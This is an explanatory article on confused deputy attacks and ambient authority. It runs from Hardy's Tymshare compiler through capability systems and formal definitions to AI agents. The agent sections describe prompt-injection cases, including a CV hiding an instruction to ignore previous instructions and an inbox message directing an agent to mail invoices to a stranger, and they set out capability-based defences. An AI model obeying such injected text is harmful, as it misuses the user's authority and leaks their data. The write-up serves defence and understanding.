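# The confused deputy problem and ambient authority in tool-using AI agents

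## What happened to the compiler at Tymshare, and what is a confused deputy?

A confused deputy is a program that someone leads into using its own authority for their purposes. The person makes a request of a kind the program accepts from anyone, and the program carries it out with rights that the person does not have. They do not have to steal a password or break into anything.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a three-page paper in the October 1988 issue of the journal *Operating Systems Review*, about a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, called the problem a common class of security incident in many systems, including the web. It has recently come up again with AI agents, programs in which a language model picks actions and other software carries them out, often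 with access to somebody's email, files or databases. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that agents reintroduce Hardy's problem because the user who asks for a task, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different parties.

### The compiler and the billing file

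Tymshare was a timesharing company that sold time on its computers to customers, who shared the machines and kept files on them. The Charles Babbage Institute's *Oral history interview with Norman Hardy* describes Hardy as one of the company's early and continuing technical leaders. By 1988 he was senior architect at another firm, Key Logic, and he dated the incident to about eleven years earlier, around 1977. He called his account a "nearly true story" and said he had changed inessential details.

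The operating system protected files in a similar way to Unix. The SYSX directory held a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. A customer started it by typing "RUN (SYSX)FORT" and could add the name of a file to receive debugging output. At this stage, the compiler only needed to write where the customer could.

Hardy's colleagues then wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they changed the compiler to collect statistics and write them to a file named (SYSX)STAT. They hard-coded that file name in the compiler. They also gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files in its home directory, SYSX, no matter who was running it.

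SYSX also contained the billing information file, (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a home files license. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm, but the mechanism would have worked the same way for somebody who typed the name out of curiosity.

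In a later retelling, a post to a cryptography mailing list titled *Do capabilities work?*, Frantz (2015) places the home files privilege on the SDS 940, one of the machines Tymshare ran. Frantz links to Hardy's paper, so the post is hardly independent evidence of the incident. But Frantz also reports that designers of early timesharing systems assumed users ran code they had written themselves and could therefore trust. A shared compiler did not fit that assumption, because its customers had not written it and it had rights that they lacked.

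### Why checking the file name fails

Hardy asks what was to blame. He first rules out the code that wrote the debugging output, because it put the output in the file the user had named, as it was supposed to.

The compiler could have checked the name before opening the file, for example by refusing any file in another directory. That would have protected the billing records, but it would also have blocked users who had good reasons to send output to other directories.

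The programmers could not have made the compiler refuse only names in SYSX when they wrote the output code, because the name SYSX did not exist yet. Adding the test later would also have been wrong. Somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might well want debugging output there, and the compiler would then refuse a request that the person was entitled to make.

The remaining option is to have the compiler check for (SYSX)BILL by name, but the directory held other sensitive files too, so the compiler would need a list of all of them, and someone would have to modify it whenever a new file went into SYSX. In practice, everyone who creates a file there would have to remember that the compiler might overwrite it.

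All of these checks use the spelling of a file's name to decide whether the customer may write to the file. The spelling can't show this, because permission depends on who the customer is. The operating system let the compiler open the file because of the compiler's own permissions.

Another possible repair, limiting the compiler's license to STAT alone, would have saved the billing records but left STAT itself exposed. The compiler needed to write only that file, but its license covered the whole directory. Even with the narrower license, a customer could name (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file and have the compiler overwrite a file the customer had no permission to write. The compiler can't lose its own permission to write STAT, because it needs it to record statistics. Hardy addresses this only in a parenthesis, where he reminds anyone attempting the problem that STAT needs protection too.

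Miller and colleagues tell an admittedly simplified version of the story that makes this clearer. The compiler's legitimate job includes writing to BILL, so it has no unneeded permission to remove, and the customer still destroys the file. They describe the problem as the compiler using access it should have for the wrong purpose. Giving programs fewer permissions limits the damage such a request can do, but a program can still be tricked into misusing the permissions it keeps.

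### Correct code that a new permission made wrong

According to Hardy, the code that produced the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when they added the home files license, even though nobody had edited that code in between.

Before the compiler had the license, it worked with its customer's authority, so a customer who named an output file could only spoil one that he could already have spoiled without the compiler. After the license, the same instruction could spoil any file in SYSX. A reviewer who read only the output code would have found nothing wrong with it, before or after the change, because the flaw lay in the combination of that code with a permission granted for an unrelated purpose.

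To catch the flaw, the people granting the license would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Hardy adds that even with a complete list of those situations, it was not clear what to do about them.

Hardy saw the same trouble building up in the operating system's rules about which programs could open which files. Whenever the developers allowed a category of program to open another category of file, they introduced security problems into previously secure programs, and whenever they added a restriction, they broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote the rule down, it took fourteen boolean operators ("and"s and "or"s).

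The home files license shows how one such clause does its damage. Strip the rule down to the part that matters for the compiler, and write $U(f)$ for "the user may write file $f$" and $L(f)$ for "the license covers file $f$". The system then allowed a write whenever

$$U(f) \text{ or } L(f).$$

For (SYSX)BILL, $U$ was false and $L$ was true, so the write went ahead. Replacing "or" with "and" would have protected the billing records but stopped the compiler from writing statistics, since an ordinary customer had no right to write (SYSX)STAT. The designers wanted the system to check only $U(f)$ when the compiler wrote debugging output and only $L(f)$ when it wrote statistics. No single formula over the user, the program and the file gives that result, because whether the compiler should be allowed to write to (SYSX)STAT depends on why it is writing.

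### Two masters

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. When the customer typed the RUN command, the compiler gained the customer's own rights for as long as it ran, and it also had authority from its home files license. In his phrase, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to keep the two authorities apart.

The programmers knew that the compiler should write statistics under the license and debugging output under the customer's rights. But when the compiler asked the operating system to open a file, it could not specify which authority to use. The request contained only a file name, and the system used whichever authority allowed it to open the file. "Confused" is therefore a slightly unfair word for the program, which did not malfunction or misread anything.

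Hardy also points to a related problem, the Trojan horse. When a customer runs a program with all his rights, a dishonest author can have the program use them against him. At Tymshare, the person running the program instead harmed the organisation that had installed it. Both are possible because a program gets all its rights at once, with nothing to tie a particular right to a particular task.

The developers later added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" between its two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use. He had a stake in that remedy, since Key Logic's operating system, KeyKOS, relied on capabilities throughout and the paper closes by recommending it. But his account of what went wrong does not depend on the remedy, and readers can check it against the story.

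### Principal, authority, deputy

The story contains most of the vocabulary that security engineers use for this kind of failure.

A principal is a person, organisation or program on whose behalf an action takes place and whose rights a system can check. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and hence the unit of accountability. The customer and Tymshare were both principals. By this definition the compiler was one too, because it received the home files license in its own right.

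Authority is the ability to cause an effect on a resource. At Tymshare, the effect was writing to a file, but sending a payment or deleting a mailbox also counts.

An access control list (ACL) is attached to a resource and specifies which principals may do what to it. If there had been one for BILL, it might have included Tymshare's accounting staff and any program with a home files license for SYSX, but it would not have included the customer. Even with this accurate list, the billing records would still have been lost, because the compiler made the request to open the file.

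A deputy is a program that acts for others and manages authority from more than one source. Miller and colleagues define it by the multiple sources, which fits Hardy's point about timing. On the day the compiler received its license, it became a deputy and the code that wrote its output became dangerous.

Defining the confused deputy itself takes more care. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a preprint on how authority passes through distributed systems, offers a formal version. It treats a privilege as a pair $(o, r)$, an object and a right over that object, and says that a confused deputy occurs when four conditions hold:

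1. the user does not have the privilege $(o, r)$;
2. the deputy does have it;
3. the user sends the deputy a request;
4. as a consequence of the request, the deputy exercises $(o, r)$.

The Tymshare incident meets all four conditions, with BILL as the object and writing as the right. But an ordinary run of the compiler meets them too. Any customer who compiled a program caused the compiler to write to (SYSX)STAT, a file the customer had no right to write, and Tymshare wanted this to happen. Deputies exist largely to do things for people that they may not do directly.

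The two cases differ because the programmers had fixed STAT in the code, while the customer chose BILL. So a confused deputy attack, as the term is used here, gets a deputy to use its authority on something that the attacker chose and could not have reached alone. The attacker doesn't need skill, since the customer at Tymshare only had to supply one file name.

### An agent in the compiler's position

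An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it. The software gives the model a description of the available tools, such as a database query, a file operation or an email function. When the model's output includes a structured request to use a tool, known as a tool call, the software executes it and returns the result to the model, which may then make another call. Surapani and colleagues define a tool call broadly, as any model-mediated request that causes a system outside the model to read, write, send or otherwise act on information. They cite a study of public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, which identified 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

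The organisation that deploys an agent, its operator, configures the tools and usually supplies the credentials, which can put the agent in the compiler's position. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example in which an employee asks a company's agent to show all employee salaries. The employee doesn't have permission to read the human resources database, but the agent does because it needs that access for administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query and returns the answer, the employee has read the salaries with the agent's authority.

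This case closely matches the one at Tymshare. The database credential corresponds to the home files license, and the operator granted it for a good reason. The salary table corresponds to BILL. The database receives a valid credential and a well-formed query, but neither shows whether the query was made for an administrative task or for an employee who should not see the result. Surapani and colleagues therefore ask whether the right principal authorised each specific tool call, which the agent's possession of a credential does not establish.

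The agent is harder to deal with than the compiler in one respect. The compiler wrote its statistics and debugging output at identifiable places in its code, which a programmer could have reviewed. An agent's tool calls have no separate line of code for each purpose, because they come from a model that has processed the user's request, the operator's instructions and any documents and tool results received along the way.

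Those documents also give people who have no dealings with the agent a way to influence it. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that gets the agent to follow the writer's instructions instead of the user's. The term dates from 2022. David C's December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated data as a command. The candidate never had access to the recruiter's system and only had to apply for the job.

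## What is ambient authority, and what changes when a request names its authority?

Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", where the user is whichever program or person makes the request. Hardy's compiler opened files with this kind of authority.

Ambient authority has been compared to a world with doors but no keys. A door opens for anyone who is allowed through. People don't show a pass, so they don't have to work out which of their rights they are relying on. This is convenient when people act for themselves, but it goes wrong when they act for someone else. If a tenant sends the caretaker to fetch a box from "the room at the end of the corridor", and that room belongs to another tenant, the door still opens because the caretaker is allowed in, even though the tenant who sent him is not.

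Unix programs normally open files in this way. According to the Linux manual page *open(2)*, a program that calls `open()` supplies a path, flags (such as for reading or writing) and, for a new file, the permissions it should have. None of these is a credential. The system decides whether to allow the call by comparing the running program's identity with the file's permissions. If a program opens one file for its own purposes and another because a customer asked, nothing in the two calls shows the difference.

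### Lists, keys and references

An access control list is attached to the resource, so a program needs a separate way to designate, or identify, the resource it is requesting. It usually uses a name, which anyone can learn and type, as the customer at Tymshare did with (SYSX)BILL.

Miller and colleagues call the missing feature Property A, "no designation without authority". A system has it if naming a resource in a request always conveys the authority to use it. They argue that no ACL system can have Property A, because an ACL points from a resource to the people and programs that may use it, while a name has to point from the person or program to the resource.

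Their Property D, "no ambient authority", requires less than Property A. A system has it if a program must select which authority to use each time it accesses something. Ordinary keys provide Property D without Property A. A person opening a locked door has to choose both the door and the key. These choices are separate, since someone can point to a door without having its key, or carry a key without knowing which door it opens.

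Property A implies Property D. Every request has to designate its resource. If the designation can't be separated from the authority, the request also contains the authority, and whoever made the request has selected it.

Object capabilities provide both properties. In an object-capability system, programs reach files, devices and each other only through references. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) describes a reference as an indivisible combination of designation, permission and the means of access. A program starts with the references its creator gave it. It can get more by creating something new or by receiving a reference from a program that already has one, but it can't turn a name into a reference by itself.

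| | Does designating a resource always convey authority over it? (Property A) | Must the program select the authority it uses? (Property D) |
|---|---|---|
| Access control lists | No | No |
| Keys | No | Yes |
| Object capabilities | Yes | Yes |

The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) quotes Hardy's summary of the idea, "don't separate designation from authority", and adds that the summary is mainly useful to people who already understand it. The compiler example makes the idea easier to follow.

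### The compiler with keys, then with capabilities

Suppose Tymshare had used keys. The compiler holds a key to the statistics file, STAT, and the customer supplies a file name and a key for the debugging output. If the compiler uses only the customer's key for that output, a customer who names STAT can't overwrite it, because his key doesn't fit. But it would still be easy to write an unsafe compiler that tries all its keys until one works. That compiler would open STAT with its own key and overwrite the statistics.

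The "switch hats" call that Tymshare's developers added let the compiler choose which of two authorities to use, but the compiler still received the file as a name. Hardy reports that some applications soon needed more than two authorities. The system also had kinds of authority unrelated to files, and the developers saw no obvious way to extend the call to them.

With capabilities, whoever installs the compiler gives it a reference to STAT, and the customer passes it a reference to the output file:

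```
compile(source, debug_out):
    ...
    write(debug_out, debugging_information)
    write(STAT, statistics)
```

Both `STAT` and `debug_out` are references, so the compiler never handles a file name. The compiler has no home files license and no access to the rest of SYSX.

A customer who knows the name (SYSX)BILL can't use it here, because the compiler expects a reference and the customer doesn't have one for BILL. An accountant who has one could pass it and ruin the billing records, but she could have done that without the compiler. The same requirement protects STAT, a case Hardy mentions only in parentheses. The compiler can write to STAT, but a customer can't choose it as the output file without a reference to it.

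The compiler's decisions no longer depend on a file's name, so nobody has to keep a list of sensitive files. A person with a legitimate reference to a file in SYSX can still send output there. The rule with fourteen boolean operators is also unnecessary, because the system doesn't search a program's permissions for one that fits.

The compiler's author could still mix up the two references and write debugging output to STAT. Miller and colleagues accept that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. They claim only that when designation and authority are inseparable, an attacker can't designate a resource he has no right to use, and so can't carry out this common kind of confused deputy attack.

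### A file name and an open file

Unix itself contains both styles, and Miller and Shapiro show them side by side with two commands that copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

In the first command, the shell (the program that reads what the user types) passes two file names to `cp` as strings, and `cp` has to open the files itself. Since the user might type any file name, Miller and Shapiro conclude that `cp` needs at least all of the user's authority over files when names are used this way.

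In the second command, the shell opens both files before `cat` starts and passes it two file descriptors. A file descriptor is a number that refers to an entry in a table of open files, which the operating system keeps for each running program. Because each program has its own table, it can't reach another program's open files by guessing numbers. The two descriptors are all the authority `cat` needs for this job, but Unix doesn't restrict it to them and runs it with all of the user's authority.

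The shell still opens files by name, so ambient authority remains. But the shell opens them with the rights of the user who typed the names, and `cat` never has to combine a name from one party with permissions from another.

According to the Linux manual, a descriptor also keeps referring to the same file after a change to the path, even if the path now leads to a different file. A program that checks a path and then opens it doesn't have this assurance, because someone might replace the file between the two steps.

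File descriptors fall a little short of capabilities. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010), a paper on adding capabilities to Unix, points out that a program with a read-only descriptor can still change the file's permissions. Its system wraps each descriptor in a capability that lists the allowed operations, chosen from about sixty.

### Two ways to let an agent send email

Like `cp`, agents often run with ambient authority. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) observes that an agent's credentials often stay valid for a whole session, during which the agent also reads documents, messages and web pages that an attacker may have written. A prompt injection then doesn't have to get past an authorization check, because the agent already has permission. It only has to change what the agent does with that permission.

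Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a supplier's question about a delivery. The agent searches the inbox for background and comes across a message from a stranger, which tells it to send the company's latest invoices to an address the stranger controls. The operator could have given the agent either of these tools:

```
send(to, text):
    mail.deliver(SESSION_TOKEN, to, text)

reply(handle, text):
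    thread = handles_for_this_task[handle]   # fails if absent
    mail.deliver(thread.token, thread.participants, text)
```

`SESSION_TOKEN` lets its holder send mail as the user to anybody, and the software attaches it to every call. The model supplies only the address and the text. If the model follows the stranger's instruction, it puts the stranger's address in `to`, and the mail service receives a valid token and a well-formed request. Like the name (SYSX)BILL, the address comes from one party and the authority from another. A stranger's text can therefore cause the agent to use `send` to mail anything it has read to any address, or to write to the user's colleagues in the user's name.

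When the user asks for an answer to the supplier, the software creates one handle for `reply`, which permits a reply only to the supplier's thread. The tool has no address field, so the stranger's text can't get the invoices sent to the stranger. The text can still affect what the agent writes to the supplier, for example by getting the agent to promise a wrong price or attach an invoice that the supplier shouldn't see.

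This protection depends on which handles exist. If the software creates a handle for every message in the inbox, one of them belongs to the stranger's thread, and the stranger can use the injected text to request a reply. Nothing outside the model then ties each handle to a purpose. The user might also ask the model to answer the stranger, which makes the stranger a legitimate recipient. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that capability checks can't stop leaks of this sort if they ignore the content and quantity of what an agent sends.

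The handle also has to specify everything that determines what the action affects. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's example policy for a banking agent issues a token that allows one transfer within thirty seconds. The token is far narrower than a session-wide credential, but the model still fills in the recipient as an ordinary argument, so an attacker's text could lead it to enter the attacker's account. They say that limiting the token is not enough alone, and their system also checks where the recipient's details came from. A token for one payment to a named recipient would have closed that gap if the issuer had known the recipient in advance.

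Many mail services may offer only tokens that grant access to the whole mailbox. The code behind `reply` would then hold broad authority and be a deputy itself. But that code would be a few ordinary lines that always take the recipients from the thread, and a reviewer could check them more thoroughly than anyone can check a language model.

### What explicit references cost

The first difficulty is getting a reference at all, because `reply` can't start a conversation. If the user asks the agent to email a plumber whose address is on a web page, there is no thread and no handle, so someone or something other than the model has to authorise the new recipient. The user could pick the recipient, and that choice can itself create the reference. An operator can't work out the right permissions beforehand because, as *The Structure of Authority* (2005) argues, the least authority a program needs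 becomes clear only when someone makes a request.

Under a strict capability model, programs also spend a lot of time forwarding file descriptors, according to a 2010 post about Capsicum on NetBSD's tech-kern mailing list. Capsicum therefore lets one program give another a whole directory. If descriptor 4 stands for the directory `/lib`, the receiving program can open `libc.so.7` inside it but can't use `../etc/passwd` to reach files outside it. This saves effort, but the receiving program again looks up files by name, within that directory. A compiler that had a descriptor for SYSX and looked up customers' file names there could again destroy BILL.

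Revoking access takes planning too. With an access control list, the owner deletes an entry. Nobody can take a capability away from a program that holds it, so some researchers have said that capability systems can't revoke access. Miller and colleagues reply that the owner can instead share a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the resource. When the owner disables the forwarder, the holder's reference stops working, and so does every copy the holder gave to others. But the owner has to set up the forwarder before sharing access.

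In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested revocation with PORTICO, a monitor that controls which tools a coding agent can use and on what. In one task, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests, and has to request access to the second. PORTICO compares the request with rules written before the task began, and issues handles for reading and editing the file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles. The model can still mention the file, because its name is in the conversation, but can no longer use that name to open it.

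PORTICO rejected all ten of the agent's attempts to reuse expired handles, while a version that granted the same access but never revoked it allowed all ten. A monitor that cancels handles should produce this result, so the test mainly confirms that the mechanism works. It provides less evidence about how hard it is to write good rules, since someone has to decide for every task what the agent may request and which event should end its access.

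Existing software is another obstacle because much of it relies on names. When Watson and colleagues cut programs off from the shared file system, even the standard Unix calls for starting another program stopped working. Program files also contain the path of a helper that the system must load first, so the researchers had to write a replacement for that step. They call adapting an application to a sandbox "non-trivial" under any framework, because a programmer has to find out everything the application uses.

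Hardy warned that designers who added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. Capsicum combines the two, and it worked better than Hardy might have expected. Watson and colleagues confined tcpdump, a network tool with a history of security flaws, with about ten lines of code, and Google's Chromium browser with about a hundred. But Capsicum protects only programs that someone has adapted to use it, and the rest still open files by name with all of their user's authority.

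## Can checking the requester's identity prevent confused deputies?

Most systems decide whether to allow a request by checking who sent it, so a natural way to fix the Tymshare compiler is to write a better access control list. Hardy gave this to his readers as an exercise.

An access list for STAT can't distinguish the compiler's statistics from a customer's debugging output, because the same program, run by the same customer, asks to write both to the same file. A more detailed entry, such as "this customer, using the compiler", also matches both requests. The compiler would have to make the two requests under different identities, which several of the identity-based repairs arrange.

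### Three websites and a photo

In *ACLs Don't* (2009), a report from HP Laboratories, Tyler Close argued that the problem is much more general than the compiler example. He claimed that access control lists (ACLs) can't make correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass from one to the next. Close submitted the paper to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which rejected it, and his page for the paper links to the rejection.

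Close (2009) gave a worked example that June on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list. Its members were discussing cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), a standard that lets a browser send a request from one website's page to another website and state which site the page came from. His example has three sites: a photo manager, a printing service, and a storage service that both use.

1. The photo manager asks the printer to start a job. The printer creates a file called `job123` at the storage service, gives the photo manager permission to write to it, and returns its address.
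2. The photo manager asks the storage service to copy `photo123` to `job123`.
3. The storage service checks that the request came from the photo manager, which has the rights it needs to both files, and makes the copy.

Now suppose the printer is dishonest and returns the address of `photo456`, another photo that belongs to the photo manager. The photo manager puts that address in its copy request. The storage service confirms that the photo manager may write to `photo456`, so it overwrites the photo.

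The printer chose `photo456` as the destination, although it had no permission to write there. The storage service received only the name of the site that sent the request. Better identity checks wouldn't help, because they would correctly confirm that the photo manager sent the request.

Ian Hickson, arguing the other side, replied that this was simply a case of trusting hostile input. He didn't see why the photo manager would trust an address from the printer when that address might point to the photo manager's own data. Close asked what check the photo manager should have made.

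The photo manager could prevent this by keeping a list of its own photos and refusing to use any of them as a destination. But it would also have to refuse files from other print jobs, and anything else it can write to for some other purpose, so it would end up keeping its own copy of the storage service's access rules. Hardy rejected the same idea for the compiler.

The photo manager could instead ask the storage service whether the printer may write to `photo456`. Alan Karp, a security researcher formerly at HP Labs, objects to this kind of check in a reply to Miller (2026) in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*. He says that in many situations, letting a deputy learn what a requester is allowed to do would violate policy or even the law, and gives HIPAA, the American health privacy law, as an example.

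Close's remedy was the web-key, a web address that contains an unguessable key and so works as a capability. The three sites exchange messages in the same format as before, but the printer can't return the web-key for `photo456` unless somebody has given the printer that web-key.

Other participants doubted how much the argument proved. Stachowiak (2009) told Miller that the literature he cited mostly addressed whether capability systems have various flaws and can do what ACL systems do, and didn't show that the science of designing secure systems was settled. Barth knew of no experiment or data that could settle the question, and cited his own paper on the dangers of mixing object capabilities and access control in one system. Van Kesteren wrote that he and others were not convinced there was an issue. In a message that Sicking (2009) quotes, Stachowiak describes one school of thought as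 building on the existing model, which the web is probably stuck with, and finding practical ways to reduce its risks.

That last point is reasonable advice for running a standards process. But none of these replies explains how the storage service could have distinguished the legitimate copy request from the harmful one, and Hickson's answer leaves that task to the photo manager.

### Switching identities

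Tymshare's "switch hats" call let the compiler use two identities, the customer's to open the debugging file and its own to open STAT. If a customer then named BILL or STAT as the debugging file, the operating system would refuse to open it.

Some applications soon needed to switch between more than two identities, and Close's example shows why. The photo manager has its own rights, but when it uses an address from the printer, it would need to act as the printer. It doesn't have the printer's credentials, and the printer would be unwise to share them, since the photo manager could then do anything at the storage service that the printer can.

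Karp (2019), in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, proposes a test. Alice calls Bob's service and tells it to use Carol's service. If Bob can't call Carol's service with Alice's permissions, Karp says, there is a confused deputy vulnerability. He expected people to suggest that Bob log in to Carol's service as Alice, which he considered a gross violation of least authority, the principle that a program should have only the authority its task needs. Bob would get all of Alice's rights at Carol's service to use one of them.

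The test is a quick way to find suspicious designs, but it isn't a definition. Kevin Reid pointed out in the same thread that it gives a false alarm if Carol's service requires no permission.

Unix has a version of the two hats. A program file can have a set-user-ID flag, which makes the program run with the rights of the file's owner while the system records which user started it. The program can switch to that user's identity before opening a file the user has named, then switch back. William Leslie, replying in Miller's 2026 thread, compares Tymshare's home files license to this facility.

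Set-user-ID therefore records an owner and a user, but not who supplied a file name. The programmer also has to switch identities at every point where the user's choices matter, and some of those points come before the program's own code starts. Leslie's example in Karp's 2019 thread is `LD_PRELOAD`, a setting that lets a user name a library to load into a program. If a system applies that setting to a set-user-ID program owned by the administrator, the user's library runs with the administrator's rights. Linux now restricts the setting for such programs.

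### Looking back at who called

Java instead worked out who was responsible from the calls in progress. When one piece of code calls another, the system adds an entry called a frame to a list called the stack, and removes it when the call finishes. In the simple version from Netscape 3.0 that the book *Securing Java* describes, each frame records whether its code belongs to the system or is untrusted, and has a flag that system code can set to enable its full privileges. Before a dangerous operation, Java checks the stack, starting from the newest frame. If it reaches untrusted code before a set flag, it refuses the operation.

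A compiler written as Java system code could set the flag when writing statistics and leave it unset when writing debugging output. If a customer's untrusted code called the compiler and named BILL, the customer's frame would still be on the stack, so the write would fail. Forgetting the flag is also less dangerous than forgetting to switch hats, because the programmer gets a refusal instead of an overwritten file.

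But the call stack contains only calls that haven't finished. Suppose trusted code asks an untrusted plug-in where to save a document. The plug-in returns the name of a protected file, its frame leaves the stack, and the trusted code opens the file with no untrusted code on the stack. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann (2007) report in *Beyond stack inspection* that earlier researchers had shown this flaw, in which unauthorised code that is no longer on the stack can still influence a sensitive operation. Similarly, the printer in Close's example returns an address and takes no further part.

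Close thought that stack inspection would do even worse in a browser. In a passage that van Kesteren (2009) quotes, he points out that the browser distinguishes code only by the site it came from, so it can't tell apart widgets running in the same page.

In *Access Control Based on Execution History*, Abadi proposes fixing this by basing a program's rights on the code that has run so far, including code that has already returned. The system would then still take the plug-in into account when the trusted code opened the file. Pistoia and colleagues accept that the history-based approach is safe, but say it can block authorised code. A program that has run one untrusted plug-in may lose rights it needs for unrelated work.

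Abadi, Birrell and Wobber (2005), in *Access Control in a World of Software Diversity*, built a history into the principal's name. If Andrew logs in at the console, starts the Bash shell and uses it to run `cat`, a request by `cat` to open a file comes from this principal:

```
/bin/login @ /users/andrew + /bin/bash + /bin/cat
```

The `+` sign means that one program started another. The `@` sign means that a program adopted a role. Here, the role records that the login program accepted Andrew's password. An access control list is a pattern, and the system allows a request if the principal's whole name matches the pattern.

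This design can solve Hardy's exercise. The compiler could start a copy of itself in a role called `/roles/stats`, and the access list for STAT could accept only the compiler in that role. The compiler would write debugging output without the role, so if a customer named STAT as the output file, the write would be refused.

The programmer still has to separate the two jobs, as one of Abadi and colleagues' own examples shows. They give a list that lets Microsoft Office programs access some auxiliary files, no matter who runs the programs, and say it prevents users from doing anything else with those files. But if the list grants write access, a user could tell Word to save a document under the name of an auxiliary file. The principal's name would match the pattern, and Word would overwrite the file.

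The history also has gaps. A program marked as a service runs under its own name alone, so a shared service starts with no record of who invoked it. The design covers only a single computer, and Abadi and colleagues left distributed systems for later work.

More fundamentally, the name lists the programs that ran, not the sources of their inputs. Suppose Andrew compiles a downloaded project, and a stranger's settings file in it names one of Andrew's documents as the output. The name on the request includes Andrew's login, his shell and the compiler, but not the stranger, because Andrew didn't run any of the stranger's programs.

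### A definition of freedom from attack

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) give what they believe is the first formal definition of when a program is free from confused deputy attacks. They use a small programming language in which each memory location has an owner and some principals have more authority than others. Code can write to a location only if it runs with at least the owner's authority.

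They compare two sets of rules. The access control rules check the code's authority each time it writes. The capability rules check earlier, and stop code from holding a write reference that it has no right to use. They prove that both sets of rules prevent unauthorised writes, and that the access control rules allow strictly more programs. For example, a program may store a reference to a location that it can't write to. The access control rules allow this because storing the reference doesn't change the location, but the capability rules stop it.

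Both sets of rules require a program to present a reference whenever it writes. Rajani and colleagues say this requirement is similar to Miller and colleagues' Property D, the absence of ambient authority. The requirement alone doesn't prevent the compiler attack, which still succeeds under the access control rules.

For the definition, imagine that an attacker can insert any code at one point in the program, where it runs with the attacker's own authority. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if every location the attacker wants to overwrite meets at least one of two conditions:

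- it ends up with the same value whatever code the attacker inserts; or
- the attacker could have written its final value there directly.

Write $F_c(r)$ for the final value of location $r$ when the attacker inserts code $c$, and $D_c(r)$ for its final value when $c$ runs alone with the attacker's authority. For every $c$ and every such location $r$, the definition requires that

$$F_c(r)=F_{c'}(r)\ \text{for every } c' \quad\text{or}\quad F_c(r)=D_{c''}(r)\ \text{for some } c''.$$

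(Only runs that finish count.)

Their compiler reads a program from a location `source`, compiles it, and writes the result wherever `output` points. The customer can write to both locations:

```
customer:   output := reference to BILL
            source := some program
compiler:   (file in output) := compile(source)
```

Under access control, the attack runs to completion. BILL fails the first condition because two different source programs leave different contents in it, and it fails the second because the customer can't write to it. Under the capability rules, the attack stops at the first line because the customer can't produce a reference to BILL. The customer can only put a reference in `output` if it is for a file they could have overwritten anyway.

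So far this agrees with Hardy. But Rajani and colleagues then describe three attacks that the capability rules miss. Here they are in terms of the compiler, which has its own reference to STAT, while the customer can write to `label`, `flag` and `output`:

```
value attack:         STAT := label
implicit influence:   if flag then STAT := 41 else STAT := 42
initial heap:         (file in output) := label
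```

In the value attack, the compiler always writes to STAT, but the customer decides what it writes. Rajani and colleagues suggest that this could represent SQL injection, in which text that an attacker sends to a web server changes the server's commands to a database.

With implicit influence, the customer only sets `flag` and the compiler writes one of its own two numbers, so the customer doesn't supply the number here either.

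The initial heap attack depends on what is in memory when the program starts. `output` already holds a reference to STAT that the customer couldn't have put there. The customer changes only `label`, and the compiler copies it into STAT.

In all three cases, the customer changes a file they can't write to, and never handles a reference to it, so the capability rules have nothing to block.

### When capabilities are enough

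The definition is too strict because it forbids some things that deputies are supposed to do. For example, when a compiler charges by file size, customers affect their bills by submitting longer programs. Rajani and colleagues therefore let the programmer mark part of a program as endorsed, meaning that it intentionally acts on someone else's input. The definition then applies only to the code between endorsed parts. In the full compiler example, the line that calculates the bill is endorsed, but the program still fails to meet the definition because of the line that writes to `output`.

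Endorsement is a statement of intent. It doesn't check that the endorsed code calculates the right bill.

With that exception, Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every attack under two restrictions. Code with more authority than the attacker must not contain a write reference to any location that the attacker wants to overwrite but can't write directly. The initial memory must not contain such a reference either. Under these restrictions, the compiler couldn't have its own reference to STAT except in an endorsed part. Rajani and colleagues call the restrictions very strong and say they make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

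Their alternative is provenance tracking, which labels each value with the sources that influenced it. They start from the access control rules and base each label on the owners of the locations that the program read to compute the value. When the program writes to a location, the write fails if the labels show that somebody with less authority than the location's owner influenced either the value or the reference, unless the code is endorsed.

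A simple version tracks only the values a program reads and copies. It stops the value attack because `label` came from the customer, and it stops the initial heap attack because the reference came from a location the customer owns. It misses implicit influence because the numbers 41 and 42 are the compiler's own. The formal proof for this version still assumes that the compiler's code contains no references to protected locations.

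Full provenance tracking also labels the program's current position. When the program enters a branch, its position takes on the label of the condition, and any write inside the branch must pass a check on that label as well. This check blocks the write to STAT because the customer influenced `flag`. Rajani and colleagues prove that this version prevents all confused deputy attacks in their language, with no restrictions on the program or its memory beyond the exception for endorsed parts.

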